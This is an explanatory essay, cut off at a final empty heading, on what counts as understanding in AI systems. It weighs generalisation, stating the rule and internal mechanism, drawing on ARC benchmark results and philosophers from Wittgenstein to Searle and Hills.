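# What counts as understanding in an AI system: success in new conditions, stating the rule, and internal mechanism

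## What it means to ask whether an AI system understands

Machine understanding is a topic in artificial intelligence research, cognitive science and philosophy. It concerns whether a computer system can understand something, such as a language, a physical law or the rule of a puzzle, and what observations would show that it does. Researchers disagree on both points. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that debates over whether current systems understand often stem less from the evidence than from differing assumptions about what understanding requires.

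*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance in metres, t the time in seconds and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula leaves out air resistance, which the measurements in the table include.

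Suppose someone asks both programs about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres. If LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds, it returns nothing. A programmer could fill the gap by averaging the neighbouring entries. Without air resistance, those would be 19.6 metres at two seconds and 44.1 at three, so the patched program would return 31.9, which is near enough for many purposes. But if the table stops at ten seconds, this method can't produce an answer for twelve, because there is no later entry to average.

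Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about which of two programs has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scores better. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its internal workings capture something about why the distances come out as they do. They agree on all the numbers, so running the test again would not bring them closer to agreement.

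### Constituting understanding and being evidence for it

The scientists disagree about what understanding is. Dr Decode treats a test score as evidence of understanding, much as a high temperature is evidence of an infection, though a patient can have either without the other. Dr Benchmark considers the score to be at least part of understanding itself.

Anyone who treats a test score as evidence of understanding needs a reason to think the score reflects understanding, and a reason that holds for people may not hold for machines. Chen and colleagues use the example of the American bar exam. A law student's high score is decent evidence of legal understanding because it plausibly reflects knowledge along with relevant experience and abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored within the top 10%, but it has no legal experience and may lack the ability to generalise that a high score indicates in people.

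Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. Model-based accounts locate understanding in a system's internal properties, such as its representations and algorithms, while ability-based accounts locate it in what the system can do. Someone who cares about abilities need not accept Dr Benchmark's verdict, because EQUATION also performs better if the ability in question covers times that the table does not list. Supporters of both families can therefore agree that EQUATION understands more and still disagree about why. Their disagreement returns when a system gives excellent answers but has suspicious internal workings, as in John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's machine that runs on look-up tables.

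Each family has a known difficulty. An internal representation might not guide behavior. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. And nobody ever observes an ability in full. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. A finite set of tests can't settle which, so the tester has to choose.

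Some philosophers add further requirements to either account. One is that a system's representations must have the right causal history connecting them to the thing understood. Chen and colleagues mention an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On the historical view, this is a judgement about strawberries because the training pictures in that class were of strawberries. The other requirement is subjective experience, which is most plausible for understanding something like another person's grief and least plausible for arithmetic. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, and experiments on language models rarely provide evidence about it.

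Accounts that combine internal and behavioral conditions are also common. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to its target and supports reliable prediction. The first two conditions concern the inside of the system, and the last is at least partly about what the system can do. All of these accounts can treat understanding as a matter of degree. On a model-based view, for instance, a system that contains Newton's laws of motion understands the planets more deeply than one that contains only Kepler's laws, since Kepler's follow from Newton's.

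### Which system, and understanding of what

Chen and colleagues put the general question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. If either S or T is left vague, arguments about the answer may be impossible to settle.

EQUATION may understand T if T is how distance depends on time for an object dropped near the Earth's surface without air. Saying that it understands gravity is a much larger claim, which the formula alone does not support.

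S can refer to different things. "Language models" names a whole class of systems, while GPT-3.5 is one trained member of that class. Chen and colleagues distinguish both from a trained model that has help while it runs, such as a search tool or a person who coaches it through a problem, and from the model and helper treated as one unit. The last two can consist of exactly the same parts, but they differ in whether the claim credits the model, given its help, or the whole combination.

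The choice of S can change a result substantially. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of unfamiliar games under two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it can carry forward. The model's best score was 62.7% with a harness that let it keep only the notes it had chosen to write down, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The gap was wider at the "low" setting for reasoning effort, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The claim that GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of a new game is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

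In most research on machine understanding, S is a language model or a system built around one. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, the system chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers train the model rather than writing its instructions by hand, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a very large amount of text. Developers then refine the model with further examples from a chosen domain and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also generate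 intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

Chen and colleagues can stipulate what their imaginary systems, LOOK-UP and EQUATION, have inside, but what a real language model has inside depends on its training. It may end up with something like a table for one subject, something like a formula for another, and a mix of the two for a third, and we can't tell from its design which it has for a given subject.

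### Four ways in which conditions can change

The obvious way to tell a table from a formula is to ask about something that is not in the table. Machine learning has formal terms for this. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct answer. Training examples come from a probability distribution P, and test examples come from a distribution Q. Distribution shift means that P ≠ Q.

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) describes which answer is right given that input. A change in the mix of inputs that leaves the right answers the same is usually called covariate shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term concept shift for a change in the relationship between input and answer. It also lists label shift, in which some answers become more or less common while the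 inputs that go with each answer stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an example of concept shift in language, in which a word that used to signal a negative opinion becomes slang for something good, so a model that learned the old association misreads reviews that contain it.

A different division is more useful for questions about understanding, because tests can differ from training in four ways that place quite different demands on a system.

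The mildest departure is a new instance of the same task, such as a falling time or an addition problem that did not occur in training. If the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, P equals Q and there is no shift, even though every question is new. There is a shift when the new instances are of a different sort, for example when the numbers are much longer than any in the training data.

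A restated problem changes the wording, names or numbers but keeps the method of solution. Ananya describes such an experiment in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. Researchers tell a model that a man had beads of perspiration on his brow and ask whether it follows that sweat built up on his face. They then reword the second statement slightly and ask again. The correct answer is the same both times, so a system that changes its answer has responded to the wording.

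A changed-rule task, which researchers often call a counterfactual task, alters the rule itself so that the habitual answer is wrong. Ananya's example is 27 + 62 in base 9. In ordinary arithmetic the sum is 89, but in base 9 the number nine is written 10. Seven plus two makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 makes nine again, and the answer is 100. Whether this is concept shift depends on how much of the prompt counts as the input. It looks like concept shift if only the two numbers count, since the same numbers now have a different sum. But if the question mentions base 9, the full input differs from the ordinary question, and on a strict reading only the mix of inputs has changed.

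The falling objects show why this kind of change is more demanding. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, an object falls roughly 5 metres in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP gets this wrong, and so does EQUATION if its programmer fixed g at 9.8. Changing g to 1.6 repairs EQUATION, while LOOK-UP needs a new set of measurements.

The largest departure is a new environment, where the system starts without a statement of the task. GPT-6 Astra played the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which are turn-based worlds without instructions. The player must explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan a sequence of actions.

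All four share a practical problem. Outsiders seldom know P, so researchers who call a test question new are usually making an educated guess. Companies do not disclose most of their training data, and benchmark questions circulate on the same internet that supplies it. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that GPT-4's training data included portions of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP.

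### Stating a rule, and two meanings of tracing causes

Articulation means stating, in words or code, the rule that governs a task, or explaining why an answer is right. A system can have it without the other features described so far, and vice versa. EQUATION always applies its formula but never states it, because it prints only a number. A programmer could store the sentence "distance grows with the square of the time" in LOOK-UP for it to print on request. LOOK-UP would then state the law correctly but still have no answer for 2.5 seconds.

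A stated rule may also be an inaccurate account of what happened inside the system. A faithful explanation reports the process that produced the answer. People give unfaithful explanations too, often sincerely. An explanation can be correct about the subject but still unfaithful, as when a student copies an answer and then gives a textbook derivation of it.

Causal explanation and causal tracing are easy to confuse because of their names, but they are unrelated. A system gives a causal explanation when it states what causes what in its subject, for example that the stone speeds up because gravity keeps acting on it. In causal tracing, a researcher changes a system's internal states and measures the effect on its output. If someone halves the stored value of g inside EQUATION and every predicted distance halves, that person has found the part of EQUATION that accounts for gravity in its predictions,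 but EQUATION hasn't explained anything. Conversely, a model can explain gravity flawlessly even if no one has learned which of its internal states produced the explanation.

### Performance and competence

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses "performance" for observed behaviour, such as a test score, and "competence" for the underlying general ability that the test is meant to measure. The distinction comes from the study of human language and thought. It matters because a system can score well without having the ability, or score poorly despite having it.

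Performance can exceed competence when a test contains a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in familiar cases but is not the rule the test was meant to measure. Ananya describes an example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense built on ambiguous pronouns. A tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A reader works out that "it" means the roof. A language model could reach the same answer because text about repairing roofs is far more common than text about repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for such clues by giving a model called RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences, which no person would be expected to answer. It still picked the right word at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

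Competence can also exceed performance. A child may fail a test because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, note that a model that has only been pre-trained may assign high probability to the right answer but be unable to reply in the format a test requires. They add that comparisons with people are often uneven, since human participants may get instructions and practice trials that the models do not. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure supports the conclusion that a system lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with its having that capacity. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is an example, given how the same model performed when it could keep its reasoning.

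That principle needs a limit, though, because someone determined enough can find an excuse for any failure. A hypothesized competence that never appears under any conditions is not very useful. An excuse is useful only if it predicts something, for instance that the failure will disappear when the format changes.

### The ARC puzzle

Much of the research on performance and competence uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few demonstrations, pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. People usually see the grids in colour, while language models usually receive them as digits from 0 to 9,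 with an arbitrary digit for each colour.

Beger and colleagues discuss a simple puzzle whose intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. A person in the study stated roughly this rule. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, stated a different one: find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. That rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the correct answer on the test grid. The small grids below, made up for illustration, show how this is possible.

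| Row of colours | Middle colour | Claude Sonnet 4's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 (demonstration) | 5 | 5 |
| 4 4 1 4 4 (demonstration) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 6 8 (test) | 6 | 6 |
| 5 2 7 (further test) | 2 | 5 |

A solver using either rule passes the first test. Only the last row distinguishes the two rules, because the numerical order of the digits no longer matches their order in the grid. Claude's rule depends on treating arbitrary colour codes as quantities, which a person looking at colours could not do.

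Beger and colleagues asked for the rule along with the grid, which tests whether a model can state the rule as well as whether it produces the correct grid. They also checked the stated rules against the grids and found that the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is reasonable support for taking the rules seriously, but it does not show that they are faithful, since a model could produce a grid by one process and then describe a different rule that happens to fit it.

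The alternative is to use more test grids. The puzzles in the study by Beger and colleagues come from ConceptARC, a set built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different" (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*). *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 newly generated puzzles on the same concepts, each with ten test grids, so that a rule based on an accident of colour or arrangement has more chances to fail. The best model tested got about 63% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. These were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they are weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the figures are better evidence of how much the scoring rule matters than of the limits of current AI.

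The leading systems have largely mastered the ARC series. Beger and colleagues report that reasoning models have passed human scores on the original puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams exceeded 85% on the harder second version and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up. What these scores show about understanding depends on which of three criteria one applies. Under the first, success in new conditions, a system understands a rule if it keeps giving right answers when the instances, wording, rule or surroundings change. Under the second, articulation, it understands a rule only if it can state the rule and explain why its answers are right. Under the third, internal mechanism, it understands a rule only if its answers come from internal states that capture the structure of what the rule describes.

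## The case for judging understanding by success in new conditions

People who judge understanding by success in new conditions treat it as an ability. For them, stating a rule correctly or picturing it well counts only to the extent that the person can use the rule. Chen and colleagues list three ancestors of this view: Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use; behaviourism, some forms of which identify mental states with tendencies to behave; and the Turing test, in which an observer exchanges text messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Wittgenstein's arguments bear most directly on rules.

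### Continuing a series

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) proposes that in many cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is how people use it. He treats understanding in a similar way. In his example, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and then says that he can go on. The watcher may have found that n² + n − 1 gives every number so far, noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or recognised the series and simply written 41.

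Wittgenstein denies that any of these events is the understanding, because each could happen to a person who then gets stuck. A formula can occur to someone who doesn't know what to do with it. The circumstances around the event entitle the watcher to say that the person understands, such as the fact that the person has learned algebra and used formulas before.

Wittgenstein concludes that application remains a criterion of understanding. Some would object that writing out numbers only applies the understanding, which is itself a state that gives rise to the correct use. He suspects they are thinking of something like an algebraic formula. But one can apply a formula in more than one way, so having it does not settle what to write next. He does not say how many correct steps would be enough.

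Wittgenstein's best-known example is a pupil who has learned to keep adding 2 and whose teachers have tested him on numbers up to 1000. When they ask him to continue from there, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. They object, and he answers that he went on in the same way. He seems to take "add 2" as other people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000". The teachers can explain again, but he may take the words of the explanation in an unexpected way too.

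If every rule needed an interpretation before anyone could follow it, the interpretation would need one too, and so on without end. Wittgenstein concludes that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people do from one case to the next. His example of a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000 and then starts adding 4 shows why the choice of test matters, since no question below 1000 would have revealed his mistake. Saul Kripke later built on this example to ask whether any finite record can fix which rule someone is following.

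But Wittgenstein's view also makes it harder to credit machines with understanding. He holds that following a rule is a custom, like playing chess, and that nobody could do it just once, alone. He imagines two people who yell and stamp their feet in a pattern that an observer could translate into a game of chess, and he doubts that we would have any right to call it a game. So for him, correct output is not enough without the practice around it. Developers train language models on an enormous written record of human customs, but it is hard to say whether that makes a model a participant in them.

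### Why a rule does not apply itself

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. He argues against the doctrine that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a proposition about how to act. He asks the reader to imagine a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly.

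A defender of the doctrine, whom Ryle calls the intellectualist, might say that the opponent doesn't really know the maxims, or that he fails to think of the right one at the right moment. Ryle replies that picking the right maxim and seeing how it fits the position are also things that people do well or badly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a rule for doing it, and doing so intelligently.
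2. Considering a rule is itself something a person does.
3. To do that intelligently, by the supposition, the person must first consider a further rule about how to consider rules.
4. The same holds for the further rule, so nobody could ever begin.

Ryle compares this to a world where nobody has money and everyone hopes to borrow some. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point with an instruction manual. To follow the manual, a person has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that skill also required a manual, the series of manuals would never end, so people must have some skills they exercise without instructions.

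Ryle finds the same regress in reasoning, using a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds a premise stating that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Adding another such premise won't help, because he lacks the ability to move from premises to a conclusion.

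Philosophers disagree about how much the regress refutes. Some take it as an argument against the idea that inner states of grasping propositions separate intelligent performance from unintelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* rejects this reading and argues that bringing in such states begs the question against Ryle. The regress does defeat the claim that every intelligent act begins with consulting a rule. It does much less against the view that skill rests on a stored state that guides action without being consulted, as when the program EQUATION computes with its formula without first consulting it. Ryle's argument therefore counts heavily against using the ability to state a rule as the test of understanding, but it leaves open whether understanding also requires the right mechanism.

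Ryle gives an example close to LOOK-UP. A man once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it in a list of road distances. But when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thinks we would say the man no longer knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, because he has it as a museum has its exhibits rather than as a workshop has its tools.

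He also distinguishes intelligence from faultless output. A circus seal drilled by its trainer can perform a complicated trick perfectly without intelligence. A recruit who learns to read maps also learns what a mistake is and how to correct one, and can go beyond his lessons. The difference would not show while both repeated what they had practised.

### Knowing what follows

Correct labelling is also easy to mistake for understanding. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom considers a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot sorts its surroundings reliably, but a thermostat does too, and so in a way does a lump of iron, which rusts in some places and not in others.

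Brandom, who takes the idea from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, says that the parrot lacks the concept of red because it doesn't connect "That's red" with anything else. It doesn't treat the claim as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". On Brandom's account, understanding a concept is a kind of know-how, a practical mastery of the inferences around it. Nobody can therefore have just one concept, so a long run of correct labels would not show that the parrot had the concept of red.

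Most of these inferences do not depend on formal logic. Someone who knows what "west" and "east" mean can infer "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton", and someone who knows about storms can infer from lightning now that there will be thunder soon. Brandom rejects the idea that they must rely on a hidden premise, "if there is lightning, thunder will follow", and a logical rule for using it. That idea raises Carroll's puzzle again.

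Language models easily answer questions like Brandom's, so critics' frequent comparison of them to parrots does not show that they fall on the parrot's side of his distinction. A sceptic would need a stricter test. Because Brandom places inference within a practice of making claims and giving and asking for reasons, the sceptic could require a system to stand by its earlier claims. It would then fail if it called a ball scarlet in one answer and denied that the ball was coloured in another. Brandom's version of the view ties understanding more closely to articulation than Ryle's does, since the moves in this practice are mostly things that people say.

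### What if things had been different?

All these philosophers want success beyond the practised cases, but they say little about which new cases to choose. Woodward (1997) offers an answer in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, although his subject is scientific explanation. He argues that a good explanation lets people answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Chen and colleagues report that he takes "seeing" or "grasping" how things connect to be the ability to answer such questions.

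Woodward's example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The strength of the field is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Anyone who can use the formula can work out that doubling the charge doubles the field, and that doubling the distance halves it. The same method of adding up the contributions of small pieces of charge also gives the field around a charged sphere, where doubling the distance from the centre cuts the field to a quarter. It shows what makes no difference too, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

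Some changes in conditions make better tests than others. A falling barometer predicts storms, so a system that forecasts from the barometer will keep succeeding on new days and in new towns. It will fail if somebody turns the needle by hand, because moving the needle doesn't cause a storm. Woodward calls this kind of change an intervention. It must be entirely responsible for the change in the supposed cause, affect the outcome only through that cause, and be uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. Turning the needle by hand meets these conditions, but lowering the air pressure to move it does not, because pressure affects the weather independently of the needle. Hitchcock and Woodward describe controlled experiments as attempts to approximate such ideal interventions.

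Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold under interventions on the conditions it mentions. His counterexample is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". It stays true whatever the weather, but becomes false as soon as he adds a penny, because putting a coin in his pocket does not make it a dime. A tester who varied only the weather could record thousands of successes without discovering this. Tests of AI systems can mislead in the same way if they vary only features that the suspected shortcut does not depend on.

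A system can answer a what-if question with just a number and no explanation, so such questions still test ability. But for language models, the questions must also be unfamiliar. Many textbooks state what happens to an electric field when the charge doubles, and a model could simply repeat that answer.

### Brittleness and the speed of learning

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) write in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that, until quite recently, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Face-recognition software, for instance, did not understand that faces are parts of bodies or what role expressions play in social life. Mitchell and Krakauer name brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and a failure to generalise robustly, as a key sign of this lack of understanding. Chen and colleagues find that people in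 vision research likewise treat a system's misidentification of a familiar object seen from an unusual angle as a failure of understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer commit themselves to less than Ryle does. They use brittleness as evidence against understanding, and they connect human understanding with concepts, which they regard as internal mental models. Someone can accept that brittle systems don't understand without accepting that robust ones do. But a critic who relies only on brittleness must weaken the objection as systems become more robust, or say what other evidence would count.

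Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, put generalisation at the centre of a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and the averaging over different courses of training, his formula comes to

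intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew about the task before it started, and experience is what it has learned from since. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the program for the test that someone would still have to work out if they already had the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is 0, and success on the test shows no intelligence.

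Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If priors and experience add up to 1 for one system and 10 for the other, their scores are 0.5 and 0.05. A test of final skill alone would give them equal scores.

Chollet defines intelligence, which differs from understanding because a slow learner may eventually understand something perfectly well. His definition is still relevant here because a system that learns an unfamiliar game from a few examples can't have relied on stored answers to that game. The formula is impractical, since there is no general way to compute the length of the shortest program for a task. ARC approximates it by giving solvers only a few demonstrations and assuming only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is.

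### Blockhead

The main objection to judging understanding by success is that a system could succeed while plainly understanding nothing. Ned Block described such a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible conversation up to a maximum length, say an hour of typing, in which the machine's side is sensible. When a person types a first message, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with that message and sends the reply that comes next. When she types again, it finds a conversation that begins with all three messages, and so on.

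Blockhead only searches a list of conversations, but the list contains a sensible response to anything a person says. This holds even if the person restates a question, invents a game or announces that "yes" will now mean "no". Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

One reply is that nobody could build a machine that searches a complete list of possible conversations. Suppose the person has only ten sensible choices for each word she types. After 80 words, which take two minutes at 40 words a minute, there are 10⁸⁰ possible versions of her side, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that converses competently for an hour must therefore work some other way.

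Block anticipated this objection and replied that his argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle. Whether this reply succeeds depends on which claim he is attacking. Even an imaginary counterexample is a serious problem for the claim that understanding consists in good behaviour. But if good behaviour is evidence of understanding, only machines that could exist matter, just as people still trust fingerprints even though two people could in principle share a set.

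A related reply is that any table small enough to build must leave out most questions. Even if a table covered 90% of the questions a tester might ask, the chance that it covered all of 50 drawn at random would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation holds only if the draws are random. If the people who fill the table can guess what testers usually ask, they can store those answers and the table will look complete. The tester therefore has to move away from the usual questions, which is the practical argument for changed conditions.

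These replies address lookup tables, but a system can use neither a table nor the right rule. A system with limited memory that passes a long and varied test must be working out its answers from something much more compact than a list, but that could still be a shortcut. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's rule about the second-smallest colour code was short and general, but it was not the rule the puzzle's makers intended.

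Under Chollet's definition, by contrast, Blockhead shows no intelligence, because its programmers supplied every answer in advance and it has acquired no skill. That verdict is satisfying, but anyone who uses it to defend the success criterion has added a condition about the system's history. Two machines that will respond identically to everything from now on can get different scores because of how they acquired their skill.

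### The Chinese Room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the most famous argument of this kind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back the characters they specify. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

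The replies to Blockhead do not work well against Searle's Chinese room. Searle's rulebook could be any program, not just a table, so it could be compact, and the argument from size would not apply. Changing the questions would not reveal the man's lack of understanding either, because Searle stipulates that the answers are always as good as a native speaker's.

Kim names three other replies to Searle in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*. According to the systems reply, the whole room understands, and the man is only a part of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word. Supporters of the robot reply want to connect the program to cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols. In the brain-simulator reply, the program reproduces the firing of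 neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and saw no understanding there.

Each time, Searle relies on the reader's intuition that nobody in the story understands Chinese. Kim questions how much weight that intuition deserves. Some thought experiments, such as the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five, keep their force regardless of the mechanism involved. But Kim argues that the Chinese Room gets its force from a specific picture of a person leafing through a fixed rulebook.

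Kim thinks two features of the picture described AI fairly in 1980 but no longer do. First, a designer wrote the rules in advance for separate symbols, so "mountain" and "river" are related only in the ways the book states. Second, the man can't tell what kind of material he is processing, so he treats a question about feelings the same as one about geography. In a neural network, by contrast, nobody writes the rules by hand, and training places related words near one another in the network's internal representations. Kim also cites limited evidence that some models can report on their own internal states in ways that depend on those states.

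Searle could reply that a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, and that a patient man could do its arithmetic with pencil and paper. The rulebook would then be a list of weights with instructions for multiplying and adding, and he would understand no more Chinese than before. Kim accepts that the formal argument may still hold, and claims only that its central assumption now needs independent support.

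A model with 100 billion weights, all of them in use, needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man in the Chinese room would need more than six thousand years to produce a single token. It is easy to be sure that he understands nothing, but the systems reply was about the process he is carrying out, and it is much harder to have a reliable intuition about a process of that size.

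Kim's argument gives limited support to judging understanding by success, because Kim's evidence against the old picture is about what goes on inside the models. Kim doesn't treat even that evidence as decisive, and points out that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

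## The case for requiring a statement and explanation of the rule

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions people who are good at something and finds that they cannot explain it. In the *Apology*, he describes asking poets what the poems they had worked on hardest meant. He says almost any bystander could have explained the poems better. He concluded that poets, like prophets, rely on a sort of inborn gift and do not understand the fine things they say.

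In the *Gorgias*, Socrates contrasts medicine with pastry-cooking. A doctor has studied the body and can give the reason for each treatment. A pastry cook only remembers what usually happens, so Socrates calls cookery a knack rather than a craft. The cook is much like LOOK-UP, the program that stores measured distances for falling objects.

In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way. But he adds that correct opinions tend not to last until someone works out why they are correct. So Socrates asks for an explanation partly because it makes a correct opinion stable, and people also look for stability when they test a system under changed conditions.

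### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills gives a detailed modern version of the demand in *Understanding Why* (2015). Suppose that p is true and that q is the reason. On her account, someone who understands why p believes both claims and, in suitable circumstances, can also do six things. The table applies these six to a made-up example, in which p is that ice floats on water and q is that ice is less dense than water.

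| Ability | In the example | Explaining? | New case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Follow a teacher's account of density | Yes | No |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Give that account without the teacher's phrases | Yes | No |
| Conclude p from q | Told that ice is less dense than water, conclude that it floats | No | No |
| Conclude a similar p′ from a similar q′ | Told that cork is less dense than water, conclude that it floats | No | Yes |
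| Given p, supply q | Told that ice floats, give its density as the reason | Yes | No |
| Given p′, supply q′ | Told that oil floats on water, give the oil's density as the reason | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six abilities concern explaining and two concern new cases. A person who has only heard from a reliable chemist that ice floats because of its density may know why it floats, but could fail on the cork and the oil. Someone who can predict what will float from its density, but can neither give nor follow an explanation, has only the third and fourth abilities. Hills would say that neither person understands why ice floats. Her account therefore includes much of the success criterion and adds the ability to give and follow explanations.

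Hills had earlier applied the same list to morality, and some of the objections to it come from moral philosophy. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's conception is too narrow and that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. On that view, a person who reliably sees what kindness requires but cannot state a principle could still have moral understanding.

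### Good explainers

Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, argues that people use the concept of understanding to identify good explainers. People want explanations, partly to predict and control events and partly from curiosity, but nobody can work everything out alone, so they need a way to identify those who can explain things. Hannon thinks people use the word "knows" for a different purpose, to identify reliable sources of information. A visitor looking for Yankee Stadium needs someone who knows where it is and doesn't need an explanation of why it is there.

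One objection is that people can recite explanations they don't understand. Hannon imagines a presidential candidate who memorises a few correct sentences about climate change without knowing what a greenhouse gas is. Hannon replies that a good explainer can usually also tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, elaborate, use her own words, answer related questions and often say what would have happened if things had been different. James Woodward looks for that last ability in a good explanation, so Hannon's good explainer must also cope with changed conditions, at least in conversation.

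The opposite difficulty is someone who understands but can't explain. Hannon's example is Barney, who can neither speak nor write but saw how the milk got onto the kitchen floor. Hannon says Barney understands why the milk is there only if he can explain it to himself. This keeps the link between understanding and explanation, but Hannon's argument started from people who need to find explainers, and an explanation that Barney can give only to himself doesn't help them.

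Hannon's claim covers only understanding why something is so. He sets aside practical understanding, accepting that a ballplayer may understand how to catch a fly ball without being able to explain it. He also accepts that people understand less than they think. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, tried to write out how the devices worked, and then lowered their ratings. Asking people for an explanation can thus expose a lack of understanding that they had not noticed themselves.

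### Competence that people can't observe directly

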